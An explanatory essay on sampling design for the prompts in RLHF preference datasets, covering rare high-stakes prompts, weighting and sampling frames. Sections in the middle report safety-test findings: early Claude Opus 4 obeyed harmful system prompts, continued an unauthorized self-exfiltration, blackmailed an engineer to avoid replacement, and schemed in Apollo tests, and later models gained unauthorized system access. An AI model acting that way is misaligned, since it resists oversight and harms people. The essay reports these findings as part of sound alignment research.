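# Choosing the Prompts Behind Human-Feedback Datasets: Sampling Design for Rare, High-Stakes Situations

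## How prompts enter a feedback dataset, and the sampling terms needed

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a large amount of existing text. This makes the model fluent but does not make it helpful, truthful or safe, so they train it further. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's responses to a set of prompts and developers then adjust the model towards the kind of response they preferred.

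A prompt here is everything the model receives before it responds: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), any earlier turns of the conversation, the definitions of tools it may use, and the user's latest message. Human judgement reaches the model only through the prompts that someone picks for the dataset. The choice hardly matters for most requests, because the pool holds thousands of similar ones, but it matters a good deal for high-stakes prompts, meaning those to which a bad response could cause severe harm. A message from someone who has just taken an overdose is one example. High-stakes prompts are rare in ordinary use, so a random draw from it will contain few of them and may contain none.

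Developers publish little about how they choose prompts. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, read the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and judged prompt selection "overall under-documented". Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, says that collecting and processing preference data well is the most opaque part of the modern pipeline. Survey statisticians have spent about a century working out how to learn about a large population from a small sample, and most of their vocabulary also applies to choosing prompts.

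### One prompt, from log to training

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether a second dose of a painkiller is safe after an evening of drinking. The developer draws that prompt from a log, and the current model generates two responses: one asks how much painkiller and alcohol the user has had and lists the warning signs of liver damage, and the other says a second dose is fine. An annotator marks the first as better. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice make one entry in a preference dataset.

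Real projects vary the middle steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT and is still one of the fullest public accounts. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and nine responses make 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt were so alike that shuffling them into the training data separately caused overfitting within a single pass, so the team treated all the pairs from one prompt as one unit. A sampling plan should also count prompts rather than pairs, because 36 comparisons on one prompt are far less useful than one comparison on each of 36 prompts. AI models can also replace human annotators, though they still need prompts to judge, and Chalkidis finds that developers increasingly rely on such feedback.

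The developer next fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and verdicts is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a beats b, given x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If response a scores 2 and response b scores 1, the formula predicts that annotators will pick a about 73% of the time; if the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make its predictions match the recorded verdicts. When the annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), and training minimises the sum of these losses over the dataset. Each comparison adds one term to that sum, so a kind of prompt that appears once in ten thousand comparisons contributes 0.01% of the terms.

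The last step trains the model itself, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. The developer draws another prompt, the policy responds, the reward model scores the response, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person looks at these responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

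maximise over π: E[x ~ D] { E[y ~ π] r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) }

Here π is the policy and π₀ the model before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's responses to x have drifted from those of π₀, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues include the penalty because a policy optimized too hard against an imperfect reward model ends up exploiting its errors. The outer E, which is the part that matters for choosing prompts, is an average over prompts x from a distribution D that specifies how often each kind of prompt occurs. Good behaviour on a rare kind of prompt therefore raises the average much less than good behaviour on a common kind.

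### Three prompt distributions

Halpern and colleagues use the letter D for the prompts in both post-training and evaluation. This works for their purpose, which is to study how disagreeing annotators' preferences combine. It is too coarse for sampling design, because a developer chooses prompts three times: for labelling, for policy training and for evaluation.

InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 unlabelled prompts to train the policy. A further 13,000 were used in an earlier step, in which contractors wrote example answers. The reward model's prompts came from both customers and contractors, while the policy's came only from customers. For the main evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers who were absent from the training data. This is a fair test of whether the model serves new users but a poor test of rare situations, because the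 held-out prompts come from the same source and a situation that is scarce in training will be about as scarce in the test.

The three sets can also come from unrelated sources. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon training recipe that uses another group's reward model. For policy training it uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, and ignores the human verdicts. For evaluation it uses Arena-Hard v2, a collection of difficult open-ended requests. The team tried a more varied prompt set but found that the reward model scored it unreliably. Reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They also left out agentic prompts, in which the model acts through tools, because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints. The other group's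 labelling choices thus narrowed the situations in which this policy could be trained. This training stage was meant to make responses harmless as well as helpful, yet none of the benchmarks that Chang and colleagues list measures harmfulness.

In some pipelines, the first two sets are the same. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Chalkidis finds in several later model families, trains the policy directly on the labelled comparisons without a separate reward model, so the labelled prompts are also the policy's training prompts.

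The effect of leaving out a rare situation depends on which prompt set lacks it. If no one labelled responses to it, the reward model has to extrapolate to score such responses. If it was missing from the policy's training prompts, even an accurate reward model had no chance to correct the policy's behaviour there. If it is missing from the evaluation prompts, the developer won't find out about either problem.

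### Populations, frames and weights

The target population is the whole collection a study is meant to describe. *Sample Design*, a set of survey guidelines from the University of Michigan (Hubbard, Lin and colleagues, 2016), describes it as "who we want to include in our survey". For a language model, it is every prompt for which the developer wants good behaviour, including prompts nobody has typed yet. The sampling frame is the pool the developer can actually draw from, such as last quarter's logs.

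Frames almost never match their populations. Hubbard and colleagues call the missing part undercoverage, and one of their examples shows how it can do more damage than its size suggests. A survey of blindness in Tibet under-represented the roughest terrain of one high-altitude township of nomadic herders, because the surveyors had trouble listing the people who lived there. Ophthalmologists believe that eye disease is most common in such places. The InstructGPT frame had a similar gap. It included prompts from OpenAI's Playground, a page for trying models out, but none from customers running the model inside live products. If mistakes do more harm in live products than in the Playground, the frame left out the more important prompts.

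Before sampling, the designer divides the frame into non-overlapping groups called strata. A stratum's base rate is its share of the frame (or of real use, which may differ). A prompt's inclusion probability, q, is its chance of entering the sample under the design. In a probability sample, every element of the population has a known, non-zero chance of inclusion, and the chances needn't be equal. Early survey practice required equal chances, but according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history in Statistics Canada's journal, Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work relaxed that condition to get more precision from fewer interviews. Oversampling a stratum means giving it a larger share of the sample than it has of the frame.

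Routine data processing also changes inclusion probabilities, sometimes unintentionally. Ouyang and colleagues kept at most 200 prompts per user. If they chose which prompts to keep at random, a prompt from someone who had submitted 2,000 would have been one-tenth as likely to be kept as a prompt from someone who had submitted 200 or fewer.

### What a simple random sample misses

In an invented example, a developer has a log of 10 million turns, each counted as one prompt. Of these, 9,899,000 are routine, 100,000 are sensitive (a bad response would do real but limited damage) and 1,000 are critical. The budget covers 20,000 labelled comparisons, one per prompt. Measured base rates depend on the product and on what counts as "serious".

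A simple random sample gives every prompt the same inclusion probability, here 20,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.2%. On average, the sample would contain 19,798 routine prompts, 200 sensitive ones and 2 critical ones.

The sample would contain two critical prompts on average, but it could easily contain fewer. If p is the critical share of the frame, 0.0001, then n independent draws all miss the critical stratum with probability (1 − p)^n. For 20,000 draws that is 0.9999^20,000, or very nearly e^(−2). The whole dataset therefore has about a 13.5% chance of containing no critical prompt, and a further 27% chance of containing exactly one. Drawing without replacement, as one would in practice, barely changes these figures. Even two critical prompts would provide little evidence. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one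 contractor because of cost.

The same expression, turned round, says how much comfort to take from seeing nothing. Suppose n draws produce no case of some event. Which true rates p remain plausible? The usual convention rules out any rate at which so clean a result would have had less than a 5% chance, so the upper bound solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n draws contain no events, the 95% upper bound on the base rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A sample of 20,000 with no critical prompts is consistent, at that confidence level, with a base rate of up to 0.00015, or 1,500 critical prompts in the log. The same rule gives the sample size needed to find a critical prompt. If the base rate is 0.0001, a developer needs about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 random draws for a 95% chance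 of including at least one.

Failure rates within the critical stratum are even harder to estimate. Suppose the sample contains two critical prompts and the model handles both well. The 3/n approximation works only for larger samples, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p comes from solving (1 − p)² = 0.05, which gives p = 0.78. A model that fails on three in four critical prompts would still handle both well more than 5% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 critical prompts with no failures, and a simple random sample would need 3 million labels to include that many on average.

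### Oversampling, and undoing it in the estimate

The obvious remedy is to draw far more heavily from the critical stratum. The sample then no longer resembles the frame, and a raw count of failures in it is misleading. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, supplied what has become the standard correction. Give each sampled prompt a sampling weight of 1/q, which is the number of prompts in the frame that it stands for. Multiply each observed value by its weight and add up:

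estimated total = Σ (y / q), over the sampled prompts

Suppose the annotators also record whether the model's usual response is a failure, much as the InstructGPT contractors ticked a box for harmful advice. Then y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the sum estimates the number of failures in the entire log. Here is one possible way to spend the 20,000 labels, with invented results:

| Stratum | In the frame | Labelled | Weight | Failures seen | Failures estimated |
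|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,899,000 | 19,000 | 521 | 40 | 20,840 |
| Sensitive | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Critical | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

The raw sample has 100 failures in 20,000, a rate of 0.5%. The weighted total is 22,940 failures in 10 million, or 0.23%. The raw rate is more than double the correct, weighted rate because critical prompts make up a larger share of the sample than of the 10 million.

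Over repeated sampling, a prompt with value y enters the sum a fraction q of the time and adds y/q each time. Its average contribution is q · y/q = y, its true value, so the estimate is right on average however unequal the selection probabilities are, as long as none of them is zero. A prompt with q = 0 contributes nothing, whatever weights the other prompts carry, and this applies to every prompt outside the frame.

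Oversampling some prompts also lowers the chance of selecting others. The course text *Unequal probability sampling* proves that the inclusion probabilities of all the prompts in the frame add up to the sample size, so when that size is fixed, raising some probabilities means lowering others. The reduction in the table looks small. Routine prompts fall from an expected 19,798 to 19,000, while critical ones rise from an expected 2 to 500. The larger critical sample lets the developer detect the 10% failure rate in that stratum. Only about 100 of the 10 million logged prompts are critical ones on which the model fails, and a simple random sample of 20,000 would have had an 82% chance of including none of them.

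### Three aims for one budget

Whether that is a good use of 20,000 labels depends on their purpose. Developers want three things from such data, and these call for different sampling designs.

One aim is to estimate the average failure rate in ordinary use. The critical stratum barely affects this average: if the model failed on all 1,000 critical prompts, the average would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points. A designer with this aim alone would rightly put nearly all the labels into routine and sensitive prompts. But such a sample can contain too few examples of rare faults to compare models on them. In the InstructGPT evaluation, contractors checked responses for specific faults, several of them concerned with harm. Ouyang and colleagues report that some categories came up too rarely in customers' prompts to show statistically significant differences between models.

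Training a model to behave well on every prompt is a different aim, and the average in the training objective works against it. If policy-training prompts follow the frame's proportions, the objective is 0.9899 times the routine average, plus 0.01 times the sensitive average, plus 0.0001 times the critical average. An update that makes critical responses much worse still improves the objective if it makes routine responses better by just over a ten-thousandth as much. In theory, this problem disappears if a policy can set its responses to each prompt independently. Halpern and colleagues give the exact solution for that case, in which each prompt gets its own best responses, however rare it is. Real models share one set of parameters across all prompts and train for a limited time, so frequency matters again. Sharing parameters can also help, since good behaviour learned on common prompts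 may carry over to rare ones. How far it carries over has to be measured, and largely determines how many critical prompts a training set needs.

The third aim is to discover failures that nobody knows about. Random sampling is bad at this even with generous oversampling, because the designer can only oversample a stratum that somebody has already defined. Searching for failures works better. Ouyang and colleagues suggest an adversarial set-up in which labellers look for the model's worst behaviour and the team adds what they find to the dataset. But prompts found this way have no known inclusion probability. If testers write 5,000 prompts and 40 produce serious failures, the developer has 40 real failures to fix. The ratio of 40 to 5,000 depends on how good the testers were, and weighting can't convert it into a failure rate for users.

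A sample designed for one purpose can mislead when used for another. When Ouyang and colleagues measured toxic output on a public set of prompts, they sampled evenly across levels of prompt toxicity to get a better look at how the models performed on the worst inputs. They warn that this inflated their absolute toxicity figures. If the inclusion probabilities were recorded, Horvitz-Thompson weights could be used to estimate the rate for the full prompt set, but not the rate for prompts from OpenAI's customers, which were not in the sampling frame.

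## What happens in situations the training prompts left out

If the training set lacks a certain kind of prompt, training never directly corrects how the model responds to it. When a user sends such a prompt, the response depends on what the model learned in pretraining (the initial text-prediction stage) and on how much of what it learned from other prompts carries over.

### Direct correction and carry-over

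A little calculus separates these influences. Sort the policy's training prompts into kinds, and let w_k be the share that belongs to kind k. Let J_k be the usual objective, reward minus drift penalty, averaged over that kind alone, so that the full objective is the weighted sum of all the J_k. Now let g_k be the gradient of J_k, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises J_k fastest, with a length that gives the rate. One training step moves the parameters by a small multiple η of the weighted sum of the gradients, and this changes J_k by approximately

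ΔJ_k ≈ η · [ w_k ‖g_k‖² + Σ w_j (g_k · g_j) ], where the sum runs over every other kind j

The term w_k ‖g_k‖² is the direct correction, and it never hurts. The sum is the carry-over from other prompts. Carry-over helps when changes that improve the other kinds also improve kind k, does nothing when they are unrelated, and hurts when they conflict. If w_k is zero, only carry-over remains. The drift penalty does not protect against harmful carry-over here, because training computes it on the same prompts as the reward. If carry-over is also close to zero, the model keeps the behaviour it had before this stage.

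Including a tiny share of critical prompts is hardly better than including none. Sampling in proportion to the invented log of 10 million turns gives critical prompts a weight of 0.0001 and routine prompts a weight of 0.9899. If the gradients for the two kinds of prompt are equally long, carry-over from routine prompts outweighs direct correction once the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds about 0.0001 in absolute value. Under the oversampled design, with 500 critical and 19,000 routine prompts among 20,000, the threshold is about 0.026. Behaviour on critical prompts therefore depends almost entirely on carry-over under proportional sampling, and carry-over still has a large effect under heavy oversampling.

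The same goes for the reward model and its labelled comparisons. Random selection can also provably leave a rare prompt misjudged even when the pool contains it. Developers need experiments to measure how large carry-over is for a real model, and the most informative public ones come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### The dataset Anthropic left out

One gap in the training prompts was accidental. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes early versions of Opus 4 that followed clearly harmful instructions in the system prompt. In one simulated test, the system prompt gave the model the role of a shopping assistant for illegal online markets. A user asked for weapons-grade nuclear material, and the model searched for vendors and recommended one. Other tests produced advice on terrorist attacks against infrastructure and purchases of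 stolen identities. When the system prompt told early versions to help a medical advice app sell sham products, they almost always complied.

Anthropic found that it had mistakenly omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. The model strongly tended to refuse harmful requests, but this tendency did not carry over to similar requests when a system prompt endorsed them.

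Anthropic restored the dataset and changed its alignment training in several other ways. The final Opus 4 followed such instructions very rarely, and generally only when an attacker supplied a harmful system prompt and wrote long stretches of the model's response for it to continue. On the sham-medicine test, compliance fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models. Anthropic does not think the omission was the sole cause, and it describes the effect of all the fixes together, so its account doesn't show how much of the improvement came from restoring the dataset. The omission also removed good responses, not just prompts.

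The problem also affected other safety tests. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined an early version and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and Anthropic attributes the results largely but not entirely to the same excessive deference.

A related failure remained in the released model. When the system prompt stated that Opus 4 had already copied itself off Anthropic's servers without permission, the model generally continued the escape. It generally avoided starting such an escape, but this apparently didn't carry over to a scenario in which an earlier copy had already started one. Anthropic found that ordinary training hardly penalized continuing an escape, and added training against it only very late.

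Pretraining can also introduce unwanted behaviour. About 150,000 published transcripts from an Anthropic experiment on deceptive AI ended up in Opus 4's pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fictional setting. An early version of the model then sometimes treated details of the fiction as real, including the interests of an invented chicken company. Anthropic took prompts from the experiment, paired them with responses based on the behaviour of an older model that had not seen the transcripts, and trained on those pairs. This largely removed the fault. Anthropic could train on matching prompts because it knew what triggered the fault.

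### Why a chat-trained model resorted to blackmail

The failure that drew the most attention appeared in an agentic test where Anthropic gave Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails. The emails implied that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, and it made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When ethical options existed, such as pleading with decision-makers, the model strongly preferred them.

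*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether alignment training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether bad habits had carried over from other training, such as coding. It concludes that a gap in the prompts was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. The paper argues that when the model faced an agentic scenario, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction.

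They have some evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a research-sabotage test when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, which suggests that alignment training had partly tied good behaviour to one character. In another experiment, they trained a base model (one with pretraining only) on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it the same generic fine-tuning as a comparison model. It misbehaved significantly less than the comparison model, although the stories did not target the test scenarios.

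The case against the other explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline run without the special documents. But those runs used environments that targeted harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about what large amounts of reinforcement learning on coding might do. Also, the fact that a fix works doesn't establish what caused the problem. The direct test would be to repeat Claude 4's training with agentic alignment prompts added and everything else unchanged.

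### Filling the gap with near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried adding the missing kind of prompt. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, in which the assistant has a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, after an AI judge had removed any in which the assistant chose the unethical option. They measured the average rate of misaligned behaviour on three tests, which gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

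The same measure covers several later datasets:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, ordinary good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-copies, responses that reason about ethics (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Ethical advice in chat (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
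| Ethical advice, without the step that rewrites prompts | 2% |
| Ethical advice, without the step that rewrites responses | 19% |

The drop from 22% to 15% is surprisingly small, given that the training prompts closely resembled the test and the assistant declined the unethical option in every training transcript. Two-thirds of the misbehaviour remained, so training on the right prompts with acceptable responses was not enough.

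To get better responses, the team added instructions to the system prompt when generating them, then removed the instructions before training. The most effective version asked the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant declined to misbehave in both the old and new transcripts, but it was more likely to discuss why in the new ones. Training on them cut the rate on the same kind of prompt from 15% to about 3%. The results were similar when the team cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

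The team also tried selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's existing preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) instead of using the AI judge, but this worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in such settings, much as Claude itself was. If so, a developer who adds prompts to policy training to close a gap also needs to train the reward model on labels from those situations, rather than rely on the old reward model to score the responses.

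Otherwise, the datasets in the table consisted of demonstrations. The model learned to reproduce an example response, and no one compared two responses to the same prompt. The paper reports similar effects from using the same prompt sets in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, but the figures come from demonstrations.

A preference dataset could easily run into the same limit. If both responses decline to blackmail the engineer and neither explains why, annotators can't show that they prefer a response with an explanation. A developer who adds rare prompts but takes both responses from the current model will probably gain less than they would expect from the number of prompts.

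### Three million tokens of advice

The fifth row of the table is the strongest evidence that matching prompts aren't needed. In this dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, while the assistant uses no tools and isn't tempted itself. In one transcript, which the authors picked at random, the security architect of a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

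A model trained on three million tokens of such chat did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The chat-trained model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Production models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies and its blackmail rate fell close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence.

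The way the team built the dataset suggests that developers still need to think about which prompts they include. The team gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was extreme action by a model to advance its own interests, along with Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The model listed relevant principles, then kinds of prompt that would test each principle, then individual scenarios. The resulting prompts look nothing like the blackmail test, but both involve deciding whether to break rules for a good end. Claude 4's alignment data already included plenty of ordinary chat, and that hadn't prevented the failure.

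The two datasets' responses were also produced differently. After generating an advice response with extra instructions, the team had Claude review it against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Without that rewrite, the advice dataset only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 19%. Near-copies whose responses were generated with the extra instructions but not rewritten reduced it to 3%, though with about ten times as much text. The 28-fold saving therefore comes from the prompts and the rewritten responses together. A fair comparison of the two kinds of prompt would rewrite the near-copies' responses in the same way.

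### Experiments that change only the prompt

Few experiments isolate the effect of the prompts. The closest one in *Teaching Claude Why* uses reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained writes its own responses, so the new prompts don't come with better responses from another source. The original environments mostly contained a harmful request or an attempt to talk the model out of its rules, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's message, added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human was always in the conversation.

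Mixing in these environments made the model improve faster on the agentic tests. The results section describes the effect as "small but significant", while the introduction describes it as substantial. A model can evidently learn something about agentic settings from prompts that look only slightly more like them. But some of the new system prompts also described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. This made the prompts harder as well as more varied, and either change may have contributed to the improvement.

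The difficulty of the training prompts may itself matter. Misbehaviour fell further when a system prompt urging the model to "stop at nothing" was placed before well-behaved responses during training, according to a note on the methods. Polishing the prompts made little difference by comparison. Skipping that step in the advice dataset raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error.

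*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines unwanted traits that a version of Gemini acquired from supervised fine-tuning, including blackmail in the same scenario. Much of the cause was the "teacher", the model that wrote the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts altogether did not.

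That comparison separates the effect of prompts from the effect of responses better than most. Including these prompts with their original responses made no visible difference. Including them with good responses helped, because the behaviour they taught spread to the blackmail test, whereas without them the model still picked up the bad trait from the rest of the data. Engels and Nanda could not identify which examples, or which features of them, made a trait persist after filtering. Their data also consist of demonstrations, so experiments of this kind on human comparisons are still missing.

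### How far alignment training carries over

In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, supported by less detail than the May experiments, but it came seven months later from people who investigate failures in newer models.

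The two accounts agree about narrow training. Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on Anthropic's broader audits, which is the pattern Lindsey describes. They differ on how often a developer can do better. Kutasov and colleagues found several methods that carried over well, but they developed them by trying many datasets on a few known tests, mostly with small and mid-sized models. Their successes show that broad carry-over is possible, but are too few to settle how often it happens in practice, which is the subject of Lindsey's remark.

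Results from other teams are mixed as well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods and data to counter ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best fixes carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to audits over many conversational turns, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that fixes carry over between different tests of a failure someone has already defined and measured, but weaker evidence that they carry over to situations nobody thought to test.

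Studies of training on documents disagree more sharply. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic articles about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a similar idea with another group's documents, some showing aligned AIs and some misaligned ones. The misaligned documents did harm on tests close to their content, but the harm tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. Which set the model was trained on made no substantial difference on more realistic chat and agent tests. The models, documents and tests all differed, so neither result refutes the other, but a developer who copied Anthropic's method could not count on getting the same result.

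Varied prompts can help a model generalise bad lessons as well as good ones if the rewards contain a consistent error. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical account of why traits spread during reinforcement learning, predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is seeking reward for its own sake.

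Events in 2026 showed that near-perfect scores on a few agentic tests can coexist with serious misbehaviour in a different agentic setting. By May, Anthropic had applied its new methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. That summer, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The blackmail and sabotage tests were meant to catch roughly that tendency. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are not evidence of how often ordinary users would meet such behaviour.

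A developer therefore has to measure carry-over for each situation that matters, but training on a situation spoils the measurement. Kutasov and colleagues call near-copies risky for this reason, since they make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. The invented log has 1,000 critical prompts, and showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 of them, which leaves about 700 for training. If those 300 were chosen at random, they would test the model only on prompts like those it trained on. To measure carry-over, the developer would have to hold back whole kinds of critical prompt, such as every overdose message or every request that involves tools. The model would then get no direct correction on those kinds until the test was over.

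## Choosing where the prompts come from

A developer can train on critical prompts, or hold some back for testing, only if its sampling frame contains them. Developers use five main kinds of frame, and each distorts real use differently.

| Frame | Overrepresented | Missing | Known inclusion probabilities? | Effect of consent and privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production logs | Heavy users and established features | Non-users and features not yet launched | Yes, for eligible traffic | Remove opted-out users, temporary chats and most business traffic |
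| Conversations that users rated | People who like to react | Users who never rate anything | No, because users decide | Remove less, since a rating can override an opt-out |
| Prompts from paid writers and red-teamers | Risks the team already has in mind | Situations the writers can't imagine well | No | Remove little, since writers know the purpose |
| Public chat collections | People willing to share their chats | Sensitive conversations and recent agentic use | Only within the collection | Remove personal details and sometimes toxic chats |
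| Synthetic prompts | Whatever the generating model finds typical | Situations that neither the designer nor the model thinks of | Only for the generator, not for real use | Remove nothing, unless real chats seed the generator |

### What a production log leaves out

Logs are the only sampling frame made up of actual use of the product, and a developer can draw from them with known probabilities. Even a careful sample of logs leaves out a good deal of that use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans and picked one message from each. The sample excluded deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts, logged-out users, users who had opted out of training, and users who gave their age as under 18.

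Several of these exclusions probably remove high-stakes prompts at a higher rate than ordinary ones. People may be more likely to delete a conversation about suicide than one about a recipe, and some users were presumably banned for seeking help with something harmful. Neither guess can be tested on the sample, because the relevant conversations aren't in it.

The damage from undercoverage depends on how much is missing and how different it is. Suppose a share m of real use is missing from the frame, and the model's failure rate is F inside the frame and M outside it. Then

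true rate = (1 − m)F + mM, so the frame's error is F − true rate = m(F − M)

If the sampling frame leaves out a fifth of use, and the failure rate is 0.2% inside the frame and 1% outside it, the true overall rate is 0.36%. A larger sample from the frame makes the estimate of 0.2% more precise but brings it no closer to 0.36%.

Consent rules determine much of m. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company does not train by default on traffic from business accounts or from the API, which other companies use to build on the model, and it never trains on Temporary Chats. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes similar rules for consumer accounts, which exclude incognito chats and the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive. A logged agentic prompt may therefore lack the documents the model was working on. Anthropic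 may also use conversations flagged for safety review, but only for the narrower purpose of enforcing its usage policy. A frame of flagged chats would contain a lot of misuse, but only the kinds the flagging system recognizes.

The unit of sampling also affects which messages enter the dataset. If a designer picks conversations with equal probability and then takes one message from each, a given message in a 100-message conversation is one-hundredth as likely to be chosen as the message in a one-message conversation. This under-represents problems that develop over many messages. Sampling directly from all messages avoids this, as does weighting each sampled message by the length of its conversation.

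### When users decide what enters the sample

Even when users have opted out of training, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if they click thumbs up or thumbs down on a response in it. For these users, the sampling frame contains only conversations in which they chose to rate a response.

This is self-selection, because users rather than the designer decide what enters the sample. In the invented log of 10 million turns, suppose that users rate 1% of routine turns but only 0.1% of critical ones, because people in an emergency are busy dealing with it. They would rate about 99,000 routine turns and one critical turn, so even labelling every rated conversation would give a developer almost no data on emergencies.

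Ratings also depend on the response. Let s be the chance that a user rates a given turn, and let y be 1 if the model failed on it and 0 otherwise. Among rated turns, the expected failure rate is too high or too low by roughly

Cov(s, y) / E[s]

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when users rate failures more often than successes. Suppose the model fails on 1% of turns. If users rate 5% of failures and 1% of good responses, failures make up 4.8% of the rated turns. If the failures please users, who complain about only 0.2% of them and otherwise leave them unrated, that share drops to 0.2%. Weights of 1/s would correct both figures, but nobody knows s. A developer can estimate it from features such as topic and length, but not from a user's unrecorded reasons for clicking.

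*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on one such reaction, the heart emoji that people can attach to its chatbot's responses. About 0.1% of responses received one. Hearts were concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a friendly conversation. The researchers built a dataset of a million responses in which 10% had hearts, so a response with a heart was about 111 times as likely to be included as one without.

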